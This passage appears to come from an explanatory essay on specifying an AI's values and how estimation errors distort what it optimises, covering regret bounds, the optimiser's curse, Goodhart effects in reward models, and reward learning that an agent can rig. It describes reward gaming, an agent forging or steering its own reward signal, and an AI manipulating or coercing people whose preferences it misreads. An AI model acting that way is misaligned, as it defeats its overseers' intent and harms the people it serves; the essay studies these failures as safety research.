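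This approach is attractive for a value specification because the estimate comes with reasons. A person could in principle read the argument that moved the AI's estimate of an action's value from 0.3 to 0.8 and object to one of its steps. A price in a logical inductor's market comes from the trades of a very large number of programs, so there is no such argument to read.

ARC's later work is still far from estimating the outcome of a deliberation. In 2025 it set the standard that an estimator, given a suitable explanation of a trained neural network, should be about as accurate as running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computing. In January 2026 it released AlgZoo, a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, as test cases for explaining a network's behaviour from its parameters. These are useful tests because anyone can check an estimate by running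 the network millions of times, whereas nobody can run an ideal deliberation even once.

The necessary arguments may also not always exist. In 2025, ARC published a conjecture that every circuit with a certain property, one that would be an extraordinary coincidence in a randomly chosen circuit, has a fairly short explanation that a fast procedure can check. If a similar claim is false for deliberations, a person's reflection might reliably reach some conclusion for no reason that an estimator could use.

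### Estimates that no answer corrects

A logical inductor improves as successful traders grow richer and gain more influence on later prices. For example, traders who bought a sentence at a low price profit when the deductive process proves it. But if the sentence is about the result of a deliberation that would take longer than the age of the universe to simulate, the deductive process will not prove it while the AI is making decisions. If the result is uncomputable, the process may never prove it.

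Traders can still correct some errors without it. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of two sentences that can't be proved individually, though it can be proved that at least one is true. A trader buys ten shares of one at 20 cents and ten of the other at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Whichever is true, the shares are worth at least $10. Trades like this push prices towards consistency, so an AI would learn not to give 70% to the deliberation approving an action and 70% to it rejecting the same action. But 60% and 40% are consistent, and so are 95% and 5%. In the example of the two planets, these pairs lead to different actions, and consistency alone can't determine which pair is more accurate.

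Researchers in the 2016 discussion considered ways of producing the missing answers artificially. One was to train the AI on mathematical claims whose truth is known, which a program can collect by generating random proofs and recording what they prove or refute. The researcher who described this method did so to show that the resulting predictor would do well on claims with short proofs, which the program was likely to produce, but very badly on most others. Claims about the outcome of a deliberation probably have no short proofs.

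Another way was to use artificial agents. Developers would choose an agent's values, place it in a simulated world, show the AI how it behaves, and score the AI's guesses against the values they chose. Christiano objected that the agents and their worlds would have to look to the AI like real people in the real world, or success in training would be little evidence that the AI could infer people's values. He expected powerful AI well before anyone could simulate something that human-like. The other researcher thought the agents needed only to be as complex as the AI's own models of people. Christiano replied that an AI can notice abilities it doesn't have. For example, an AI that can't solve Sudoku puzzles could still see that a person solves them, because checking a solution is easier than finding one, so a simulated person who couldn't solve them would look wrong to it.

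Even a complete definition of the goal may not be enough to score an action. Christiano gave the example of a person who strongly dislikes text with a hidden message. Some ways of producing text will predictably hide messages, so they deserve a low score. But no efficient test can distinguish a well-hidden message from random noise, so a trainer who knows exactly what the person dislikes still can't penalise it.

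Short deliberations give real answers, as in the first step of Christiano's later definition. But methods that forecast a month of someone's thinking well might still fail to forecast a million years of it, after the person has changed in ways nobody has observed.

### A predictor that is only partly accurate

Poor estimates may do worse than make an AI ineffective. *implementing our considered judgment*, a post on building a machine around a predictor of the "right" answer to any question, however, expresses the hope that a mediocre predictor would give a mediocre version of the right answer.

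Taylor considered an AI that predicts the plans a person would make after thinking for a long time. She argued that it would be safe if its predictions were very accurate, but might not be if they were only somewhat accurate. Simulating the person's brain would take far too much computing, so the AI might instead work out what the person is trying to achieve and then use its own planning ability to find a good way to achieve it. An AI could be excellent at planning but mediocre at recognising goals, and still do well throughout training because the goals there were easy to recognise. Later it would occasionally produce a plan that is highly optimised for the wrong objective.

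A mistake in the goal an AI infers matters more when the AI is better at planning. Suppose a hospital manager wants patients to be treated sooner, and the AI infers that the manager wants a shorter waiting list. A weak planner might propose a change to the appointment system that slightly reduces both the waiting time and the length of the list, while a strong planner might find that the quickest way to shorten the list is to make it hard to join.

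Taylor was presenting the strongest version of the case and was not completely convinced by it. One participant in the discussion replied that if a predictor has a particular flaw, there should be a closely related predictor that lacks the flaw and makes better predictions. The system will rely on the better one once some examples distinguish them. Another answered that this could require an enormous number of predictors. If predictors can vary in 20 independent yes-or-no ways, covering every combination takes 2^20 of them, or about a million, even though there are only 20 single changes to make to any one predictor. It would be better to have a guarantee that the system corrects any predictable bias it shows. Logical induction offers a similar guarantee in the limit. But both the reply and the improved guarantee assume there are examples that reveal the flaw, and there are none for the later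 stages of a deliberation.

Maximising expected utility gives some protection. An AI that assigned 60% probability to one account of the hospital manager's goal and 40% to another would look for a plan that did reasonably well under both. It would still go wrong if it assigned the true goal almost no probability, or had never thought of it.

### Goals too abstract to reason about

Christiano worried that an AI given his 2012 definition as its goal might have a similar imbalance, able to acquire power but not to reason about something so abstract. An AI gets constant feedback on gaining resources, because a plan to earn money or obtain computers visibly succeeds or fails. It gets no feedback on its estimates of what a hypothetical deliberation would conclude, so training could make it very good at gaining resources but hardly able to attempt those estimates.

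He had partly answered this in 2016. He agreed that nobody could train an optimal predictor for such a goal, and said this made him pessimistic about abstract goals in general. But people can pursue goals they barely understand, and still protect themselves and gather resources just as effectively as they would for goals they understand. He thought a person could try to maximise the outcome of an elaborate process of reflection "to the best of their abilities", and that an AI doing the same would be good enough. It would need to be close to optimal only at short-term tasks such as gathering resources, and could work out later what to use them for.

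The other researcher doubted that people do this for arbitrary goals. On this view, our intuitions about mathematical claims come from experience with claims whose proofs are short enough to find, and we have no reason to trust those intuitions about other claims. Christiano's answer also requires the AI to do little harm while it is still ignorant. In the example of the two planets, an AI that gathers resources before it reflects may destroy the organisms before it learns that they mattered.

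Christiano's later definition, with its chain of delegates, is meant to use only predictions that a capable AI would have to be good at anyway. A reader questioned whether it succeeds, because the chain may lead to people in futures that the AI considers very unlikely, and an AI seeking power has no need to understand those. Christiano replied that he wanted the delegates to be very similar to people who will actually exist, partly because very alien ones would be hard for the AI to reason about. He added that even then the AI would reason about them very abstractly and could not predict any of their statements in detail.

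## How errors in the estimate change what the AI pursues

An AI that can reason about a deliberation only in the abstract will get some scores wrong. A mistake about an option it would never choose does no harm, but greatly overestimating the score of a terrible option can make the AI choose it.

### When every estimate is close

Suppose that the AI's estimate is never wrong by more than some amount ε, for any option. Let a* be the option with the highest true score U, and let â be the option the AI picks because it has the highest estimate Û. Then

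U(a*) ≤ Û(a*) + ε, because the estimate for a* is at most ε too low

Û(a*) ≤ Û(â), because the AI picked â

Û(â) ≤ U(â) + ε, because the estimate for â is at most ε too high

Together these give U(a*) − U(â) ≤ 2ε. The left side is the regret, the true value of the best available option minus that of the option the AI chose. For example, if every estimate is within 0.05 of the truth, an option worth 0.80 might look like 0.75 while one worth 0.71 looks like 0.76. The AI would then choose the worse option and lose 0.09, but it could not lose more than 0.10.

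The specification used to measure this regret may be wrong. If it is always within δ of the value V it is meant to capture, the AI loses at most 2(δ + ε) of V, by the same three-line argument.

The bound is common outside AI alignment. *Anticipatory Portfolio Optimization* (2026) proves a version for an investor with a wrong model, whose loss is at most twice the model's largest error. *Estimating Distributions with Failure Rate Properties from Noisy Quantile Data* (2026) includes a proof about a seller who sets a price using an estimate of the fraction of customers who would pay it. If that fraction is off by at most ε, the estimate of expected revenue at price p is off by at most pε. The seller therefore loses at most (p* + p̂)ε, where p* is the best price and p̂ is the price the seller chose, and errors at other prices don't affect the bound.

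An AI's regret is at most the amount by which it underrates the best option plus the amount by which it overrates the one it picks. This doesn't make checking easier, because nobody knows beforehand which two options those will be. So a guarantee has to cover every option the AI might choose, including ones that no person has thought of.

### Why a small average error is not enough

Imagine a million plans with scores from 0 to 100. The AI estimates 999,990 of them exactly, and the best of these scores 90. The other ten would be disasters, with a true score of 0, but the AI gives each of them 100. Its average error is

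10 × 100 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.001 points

The AI then picks one of the ten plans, and its regret is 90 points. A random check of 10,000 plans would probably miss all ten. The 2ε bound still holds, but ε is 100 here, so the bound allows a loss of 200 points on a scale that only goes up to 100.

A small enough average error guarantees a limit on regret. Over a million plans, a plan that is wrong by one point adds a millionth of a point to the average. If a tester somehow knew that the average error was below a millionth of a point, no plan could be wrong by a whole point, and the regret would be below two points. With more plans, the average would have to be smaller to give the same guarantee.

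In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Fluri, Lang and colleagues studied what happens when developers learn a reward function from data, measure its average error on similar data, and then train an AI system to maximise it. They proved that a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of error there are realistic sets of data on which a reward function can reach that level and still lead to behaviour with high regret. Similar problems remain when developers penalise the system for moving away from its original behaviour, as they commonly do with language models.

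A counting argument explains why better data may not help. Suppose that developers accept an average error of 1% of the scale, and that there are more than 100 bad ways to behave, no two of which lead to the same situations. The situations that at least one of them leads to must then make up less than 1% of the data. A reward function could be completely wrong about that one and still pass. A powerful AI choosing among plans for the whole future would probably have far more than 100 bad ways to behave.

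### How far the AI moves from the tested plans

A tester can say more about the expected error if the AI's choices stay fairly close to the plans on which someone measured it. Let q(a) be the probability of plan a in the test sample, and p(a) the probability that the AI chooses it. If optimisation makes no plan more than k times likelier, so that p(a) ≤ k × q(a) for every plan, then

Σ p(a) |Û(a) − U(a)| ≤ k × Σ q(a) |Û(a) − U(a)|

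The expected error grows at most k-fold. Of the million plans, an AI could choose at random from the 1,000 with the highest estimates. Each of these would be 1,000 times likelier to be chosen than in a random choice from all million, so k would be 1,000 and the expected error would be at most 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 point. Here it is exactly 1 point, because ten of the 1,000 plans are overrated by 100 points each. The AI would have a 1% chance of choosing one of those ten, which would lead to disaster. If it chose at random from the top ten instead, k would be 100,000, the expected error would be 100 points, and disaster would be certain.

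This is the reasoning behind quantilisers, agents that pick at random from the best-scoring fraction of ordinary actions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced them in *New paper* (2015).

The bound requires a measured average error and a finite k, and both are hard to get here. People can measure the error only for deliberations short enough to carry out. The long deliberations that the AI would act on have zero probability in that sample, so no finite k covers them. The same problem arises when an AI invents a new kind of plan, even if its estimates for familiar plans are excellent.

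### The optimiser's curse

The errors so far were chosen as examples, but random errors also cause trouble. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worse than estimated, even if the individual estimates are correct on average.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option has at least as high an estimate as the truly best option, and at most as high a true score. So

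Û(â) − U(â) ≥ Û(a*) − U(a*)

The right side averages zero, because which option is truly best does not depend on the errors. The left side therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero whenever the errors can lead to a wrong choice.

The effect grows with the number of options. Suppose all the options are equally good, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The winner's average overestimate is then:

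| Number of options | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

The gap between what the AI expects and what it gets grows roughly like the square root of 2 ln n when the number of options, n, is large. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) uses the same rate to model AI systems competing on benchmarks. The growth is slow, but an AI that searches a million plans will still expect nearly five standard deviations more than it gets.

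The overestimate shrinks when one option is clearly better. In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, it falls from 0.85 to 0.54 when the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they are three standard deviations apart. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.

Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, because the winner tends to be whoever overestimated the prize most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites examples from a review. In a 1969 sale of oil leases in Alaska, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. Groups of three or four bidders made some profit, but groups of six or seven lost money.

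An AI can overestimate the value of its choice without choosing badly. If three options are equally good, the one it picks will be worth 0.85 less than estimated on average, but no other choice would have been better. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman makes the same point about decision trees, where the decisions may be sensible even though the forecast of their value is too optimistic. *Valuing Winners* (2026) treats overestimation and bad choices as separate problems, and shows that the best statistical correction depends on which one the decision-maker wants to solve.

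The optimiser's curse leads to bad choices when the AI knows much less about some options than others. Estimates for the most uncertain options have the largest errors, so these options are more likely to be the ones with the highest estimates. For a value specification, they would tend to be the futures least like anything people have judged.

### What a correct prior can repair

The usual remedy is to move each estimate towards what was plausible before the AI made it, and to move uncertain estimates further. Suppose true scores have an average of μ and a standard deviation of τ, and the AI's raw estimate y has an error with a standard deviation of s. If both are normally distributed, the expected true score is

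μ + b(y − μ), where b = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

Statisticians call this shrinkage. A very accurate estimate has a b close to 1 and barely moves, while a very noisy one has a b close to 0 and moves almost all the way to μ.

In this example, μ = 5 and τ = 2. The AI gives a familiar plan a raw estimate of 8 with s = 1, and a strange plan a raw estimate of 13 with s = 4. The familiar plan has b = 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, so its corrected score is 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 7.4. The strange plan has b = 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2, so its corrected score is 5 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.6. The AI therefore prefers the familiar plan, although the strange plan had a much higher raw estimate.

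Shrinkage removes the curse completely if the prior, meaning the AI's probabilities before seeing the evidence, is correct. The corrected score is then the average true score of all options with that evidence. This holds even for the winning option, because the evidence alone determines which option wins. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also proves that choosing by corrected scores gives results at least as good, on average, as choosing by raw scores.

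The guarantee fails if the prior is wrong. Suppose the AI believes that τ is 4 when it is really 2. It will correct the familiar plan's score to about 7.8 and the strange plan's to 9, and choose the strange plan. That plan is really worth 6.6 on average, which is 0.8 less than the familiar plan and 2.4 less than the AI expected. An AI that maximises expected utility always uses corrected scores of this kind, so it never expects the plan it chooses to fall short of its corrected score, even when the AI's probabilities are wrong.

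The correct prior for a value specification would be difficult to find. *SAGE* (2026), which describes a system for improving a language model's prompts, measured a total gain of 29.4% after repeatedly keeping the best of several prompts. It treats this figure as too optimistic and shrinks the gain from each round, using each test's known standard error to separate noise from real differences. But an AI estimating the verdicts of a deliberation sees only its estimates. If they have a variance of 20, real differences might account for 16 and errors for 4, or the other way round. The right value of b is 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, but the spread of the estimates is the same in both.

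If a second estimate's errors are independent of the first's, the AI could choose a plan with the first estimate and use the second to predict how good that plan will be, which removes the bias from the prediction. But two estimates that share a wrong model of human behaviour may both overrate the same plan.

### Very large errors and errors that depend on value

When errors are normally distributed and independent of the true scores, stronger optimisation remains useful. *Photons = Tokens* divides any gain in the estimated score into a real part and noise. For normal distributions, the real part is a constant fraction b of the gain. If b = 0.2, four fifths of the gain is noise, but the AI still finds better plans as it searches harder.

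This can fail if very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as that value grows. For example, one error in 100 might exceed 10, and one in 10,000 might exceed 100. An extremely high estimate is then much more likely to come from a huge error than from an extremely good plan, unless such plans are also fairly common.

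El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the distribution of errors in the estimate determines whether excessive optimisation is useless or harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a worse case, in which the expected true value falls without limit as optimisation becomes stronger.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether a common safeguard for language models protects against this. Developers train a model to get a high reward but penalise its KL divergence from the original model. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio p(a) ÷ q(a), whereas the k in the earlier bound is the largest ratio. The divergence can therefore be small even when k is enormous. If the original model gives some response with probability 10⁻¹² and the new model gives it 1% of the time, that response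 is ten billion times more likely, but the divergence is about 0.22.

Kwa and colleagues proved that if the reward is heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward while diverging arbitrarily little from the original model. If the heavy tail comes from errors and true value is light-tailed, such a model has no more true value than the original. But if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty on divergence makes true value rise without limit.

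They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The rewards for 16,000 generated responses were roughly normally distributed, while one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high rewards. Using the best example 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 while producing a divergence of more than 13. This is reassuring about those models, but the search covered very few of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts.

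Light tails are not sufficient if errors depend on true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Plans with values between −1 and 1 have errors with a variance of 4, and the AI scores all other plans exactly. At a very high estimated score, almost all the plans are mediocre ones with large errors, because excellent plans are much rarer. Kwa and colleagues say the average true value then approaches 0. The calculation seems to give 1 instead, since plans at the top of the mediocre range need the smallest errors to reach a given score. Either way, searching harder stops finding better plans, even though the estimates are right on average at every level of true value.

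Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied dependence more generally. For normal distributions, let v be the variance of the true values, e the variance of the errors and c their covariance. Each extra point of estimated score then brings an average change in true value of

(v + c) ÷ (v + e + 2c)

They showed that this is positive whenever v is greater than e, but can be negative otherwise. With v = 1, e = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of estimated score lowers the true value by a quarter of a point. In an example with heavy-tailed errors that tend to be largest for the worst plans, they found that the true value falls towards its minimum, and does so faster when the tail is less heavy.

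Some value specifications avoid heavy tails by limiting the scores. For example, QACI's scores lie between 0 and 1, so no estimate within that range can be wrong by more than 1. But an error of 1 is the full difference in score between the best and worst possible actions, and the example of ten disasters among a million plans required no error larger than that.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, asked how much information about people's preferences a goal must contain before a very capable AI can safely maximise it. They proved a lower bound of

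D ÷ p bits

Here p is the greatest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in. D measures how far the safe level of value exceeds the level an AI would reach by maximising an arbitrary goal. If the safe level is 0.5, the arbitrary goal gives about 0.001 and p is one in a billion, then D is about 4 and the goal needs about 4 billion bits. For a coding agent, they suggest that a single safe outcome might take terabytes to describe, and that the goal might need to cover millions or billions of such outcomes.

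The proof assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing one reveals nothing about another. Marklund and colleagues extend it to groups of similar outcomes, but the groups still have to be independent. The verdicts of a single deliberation would not be independent, since the same people would apply the same principles to each. Indirect normativity also specifies where to find information about values instead of writing it all down. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a short value specification, though the AI would still have to obtain a great deal of information by following it.

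Under the same assumptions, an AI that acted at random would be useless but harmless, and the danger would come from the AI's competence. Marklund and colleagues also proved that, for any limit on how much information a goal can contain, some goal within that limit leads to better results than random behaviour if an AI optimises it weakly enough.

### When the AI's actions affect what it learns

In the examples so far, the AI's errors are determined before it chooses an action. An AI that is still learning its goal may also be able to take actions that change its later estimates of that goal. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) tests this with a simulated child who must learn from a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor.

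The child moves around a small grid. Collecting money is worth 10 if banker is the right career, and collecting a stethoscope is worth 1 if doctor is right. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the total. If the child has asked neither parent, it gives each career a probability of one half. Once it asks, it adopts the answer.

In one experiment, the child knows that both parents would say "doctor" if asked. Asking would make money worthless to it, so it never asks. Instead, it walks straight to the money and counts half of the banker's reward, for a total of ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the correct goal of becoming a doctor, this behaviour is worth −0.1.

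Armstrong and colleagues compared this child with a corrected learner. Its goal is defined by what the mother would say if it followed a default plan of going to ask her. It already knows the answer would be "doctor", and avoiding her doesn't change what she would have said. It collects the stethoscope and gets 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. They ran other versions too:

| What the parents would say | Ordinary learner's own valuation | Its true value | Corrected learner's true value |
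|---|---|---|---|
| Both say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second case, the ordinary learner walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows, because the banker's reward counts in full only once it has heard the answer. In the third case, it asks the father because he is nearer, although the mother's answer is the correct one.

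Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change the average of the goals it expects to end up with. They proved that the goals in any riggable process can be relabelled so that the agent accepts a guaranteed loss according to every goal it is considering.

Preventing rigging is not quite enough. Suppose an agent will play chess as white or black depending on a coin toss, and can arrange beforehand to be rewarded when its opponent wins. The arrangement doesn't change the chance that the agent will be rewarded for a white win, which is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will still make the arrangement, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

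The stronger condition is that the process be uninfluenceable, meaning that the right goal depends only on facts the agent can discover but not change. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of telling an agent to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour. The agent could write the reward itself. If the instruction instead refers to what someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by forging a note.

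Christiano's 2012 definition refers to a fixed calculation, and QACI refers to the answer a person would have given to a different question. The AI cannot change either, so U is safe from this kind of influence. Christiano's later definition is more exposed because its delegates are future people whom the AI's actions could affect. It relies on the earlier people to reject delegates whom the AI has manipulated.

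The experiment's corrected learner knew what the mother would say, an advantage that a real AI would lack. An AI with a fixed but incomputable goal has to estimate the answer, and it can choose which evidence and arguments to examine. A sound reasoner can't expect to move its own estimate in a chosen direction this way. If it gives a verdict a probability of 60%, the probability it expects to hold after further thought must also be 60%, because any predictable rise should already be part of the estimate. A less careful AI could examine only the arguments for the verdict that permits its easiest plan, reach 95%, and act on that figure.

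Armstrong and colleagues also point out that designers who want an uninfluenceable goal have to settle much more beforehand, because a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The designers would even have to define "asking" and "parent" exactly, which is the same difficulty as writing a value specification that nobody can correct later.

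## Errors from wrong assumptions about people

Many specifications get their values from people, so they need a theory of how someone's values relate to what that person does or thinks. MetaEthical.AI infers preferences from a causal model of the brain. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a standard machine learning method, infers them from behaviour as a reward function, which here means a score for everything that could happen to the person. A mistake in the theory becomes part of the definition of value, and better estimates can't correct it.

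### Opposite values behind the same choices

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the example of Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only four tens can beat. Bob is very unlikely to have them, but he has been betting as if he does. Alice calls, so they compare hands and the winner takes the money.

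When Alice calls Bob's bet in poker, she may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and trust his confidence that he has the better hand. These goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. Watching her play when she already knows Bob's cards would help an observer work out her goal, but only if the observer assumes that she usually acts sensibly.

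Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function R together with a planner p, which turns values into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. The behaviour is p(R). They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour anyway. Three absurd theories therefore fit everything a person will ever do:

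| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| To do exactly what they do | Always picks the best option |
| To avoid doing exactly what they do | Always picks the worst option |
| Nothing in particular | Acts the same way whatever they want |

More observation can't exclude any of these reward functions. An AI that has to choose a plan without knowing which one is right can't rule out a regret at least half as large as the maximum possible.

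When rival theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a theory, and found that preferring simpler theories doesn't help here. Given a program for the person's behaviour, each theory in the table needs only a few more lines. A realistic theory needs much more detail, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. Reversing both the values and the planner of a realistic theory adds almost nothing to its length, so simplicity can't distinguish the right values from their opposites. The argument is partly informal, and it assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true theory is one character long.

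To get further, an AI needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs that observation alone can't provide about what people value or what counts as sensible behaviour. People make such assumptions about each other all the time. Ku built several into MetaEthical.AI, including the requirement that a person's decision algorithm choose suitable means to its ends, which should exclude the theory that people always pick the worst option. Ku's program also has a model of the brain. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that the details of Alice's thinking could show whether she was calculating the odds or judging Bob's confidence, but only if the observer knows what the parts of her brain represent.

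Christiano's 2012 definition and QACI avoid this form of the problem because they rely on a person's answer instead of inferring values from choices. Any two theories that agree about all of Alice's behaviour also agree about what she would write, so neither definition depends on which theory is correct. But the people in the deliberation still have to separate their own preferences from their mistakes, and they may do it badly.

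If an AI maximises a person's inferred reward function and believes that the person pursues it imperfectly, it has a reason to interfere, because it can score higher by making the person behave differently. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this interference can include manipulation or force. If the AI has mistaken a real preference for a bias, it might also remove the person's ability to object.

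Experiments can settle some narrower questions. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) points out that behaviour alone may not reveal a user's bias, because a biased user in one environment can behave just like an unbiased user in an environment with rescaled rewards. For example, someone who gives too much weight to good meals at a restaurant may return as often as an unbiased person would if the food were better. A researcher who could change the food might be able to tell the two cases apart.

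*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods for inferring preferences and beliefs, also suggests changing people's circumstances and observing what they do. It warns that a model with a wrong assumption can fit behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong rewards. Some predictions about new circumstances are reliable even when the rewards are uncertain. Beliefs are also easier to infer when the goal is already known, as with a player who is serving and whose reward is 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing. People writing a value specification lack this advantage because they are still trying to find the goal.

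### Small errors about how people choose

Many IRL methods assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but not always:

probability of an option ∝ e^(β × value of the option)

A larger β means more reliable choices. Nobody thinks this model describes people exactly, so it matters how much harm a small error in it can do.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the harm as a distance between two reward functions, which is 0 if they rank every way of behaving in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. They proved that if a model's predictions vary continuously with the reward function, as they do under noisy rationality, even a tiny error in predicted behaviour rules out any guarantee of a distance below 1.

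Suppose β is 1 and a person values tea at 0.01 and coffee at 0. The person will choose tea 50.25% of the time. If the values were reversed, the figure would be 49.75%. A model that is wrong by half a percentage point about the person's choices could therefore infer the opposite preference. Someone who hardly cares about the difference would lose little from this error, but someone who cares a great deal and chooses carelessly would make the same choices and lose much more.

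A wrong estimate of how much people discount the future can also cause large errors. Suppose a reward tomorrow is worth 0.98 of the same reward today to some person, but the AI assumes 0.99. The person values tea at 1 and coffee at 0, and always chooses tea. One reward function that fits gives 1 for tea, while coffee gives 990 today and −1,000 tomorrow. Using the AI's figure, coffee is worth

990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0

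so the AI correctly predicts that the person will choose tea. Using the person's own figure, coffee is worth

990 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 10

If the AI adopted this reward function and later learned the right discount factor, it would serve coffee.

Skalse and Abate proved that with any error in the discount factor, however small, the distance between the reward functions can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5. If we picture each standardised reward function as an arrow, two arrows at this distance are 60 degrees apart, while unrelated ones are 90 degrees apart. The same limit applies if the AI is slightly wrong about the probabilities of an action's outcomes. For example, rewards of 1,000 and −1,000 cancel out if each outcome has a 50% chance, but not if the chances are 51% and 49%.

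A wrong β is much less serious because it leaves the inferred ranking unchanged, as Skalse and Abate showed in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). It does change the size of the inferred values, which could matter when a specification combines several people's preferences.

These are worst-case results, so a single strange reward function, such as one that values coffee at 990 today and −1,000 tomorrow, is enough to prevent a guarantee. Nobody is likely to have such values. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that excluding such functions might restore some guarantees, but these would apply only if the person's true values were among the functions that remain.

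Hong, Bhatia and Dragan are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), although they also begin with a bad case. A person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden value θ determines whether they prefer low or high numbers. The AI sees the person pick 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. But θ is close to 0, and the person picked 1 because they hugely overrate numbers in a tiny range around it. If the range is narrow enough, the AI's model is almost exactly right about the person's behaviour overall, yet its estimate of θ is as wrong as it could be. This requires the person's bias to fall exactly where the AI has its data, which would be unlikely.

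They then proved a bound for better-behaved cases. It requires strong log-concavity, which roughly means that as a value increases, an option that has become less popular never becomes more popular again. If θ̂ is the AI's estimate, then

average of (θ̂ − θ)² ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average KL divergence between the person's choices and the model's

Here c is larger when the evidence distinguishes more sharply between values. If c is 1 and the divergence is 0.02, the average squared error is at most 0.04, so the typical error is at most 0.2. Halving that limit to 0.1 requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

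Hong and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause, but it can be too loose to be useful. For five possible actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, their formula gives a bound of about 167, which barely constrains the error in θ.

In experiments by Hong and colleagues, the errors were much smaller. They simulated people walking through a grid who underestimated the chance of slipping or gave too much weight to nearby rewards. They also recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game and had the AI infer where the landing pad was from how they flew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The AI's estimate of the location improved as the researchers changed its model of the players from near-perfect play towards their actual behaviour.

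This is encouraging, but the AI had to infer only one number, and the researchers could move its model directly towards behaviour they had already recorded. The proof also assumes that only one reward function fits the data best, which Skalse and Abate say is false in most real cases. The tea and coffee example depends on several reward functions fitting equally well.

*Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming noisy rationality did far more harm than the differences between kinds of irrationality. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward, unaware of a better one further away. An AI that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good.

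A more recent paper, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), tries to correct for bias by adjusting β for each response. When a question misleads many people, an AI trained on human feedback can then still learn from those who avoid the bias. Someone still has to decide which responses are biased, and that decision is also a normative assumption.

### Whether people have a utility function to find

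Skalse and Abate say in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science. Taylor concluded in 2016 that the designers of a method for extracting values would have to solve cognitive science at the first attempt, because the method has to be right the first time.

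Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI agents, thought the AI could do much of that work. Kosoy imagined an intelligent alien species with its own values and biases. If the aliens cooperated, thousands of brilliant people studying them for generations would probably learn what they valued. If that were impossible, it seemed that nobody could understand even another human's values. Scientists discover physical laws through a similar search, which a mathematical theory of induction can describe without stating the laws beforehand. Kosoy argued that a specification could likewise describe the search for a person's values and leave the psychology to the AI.

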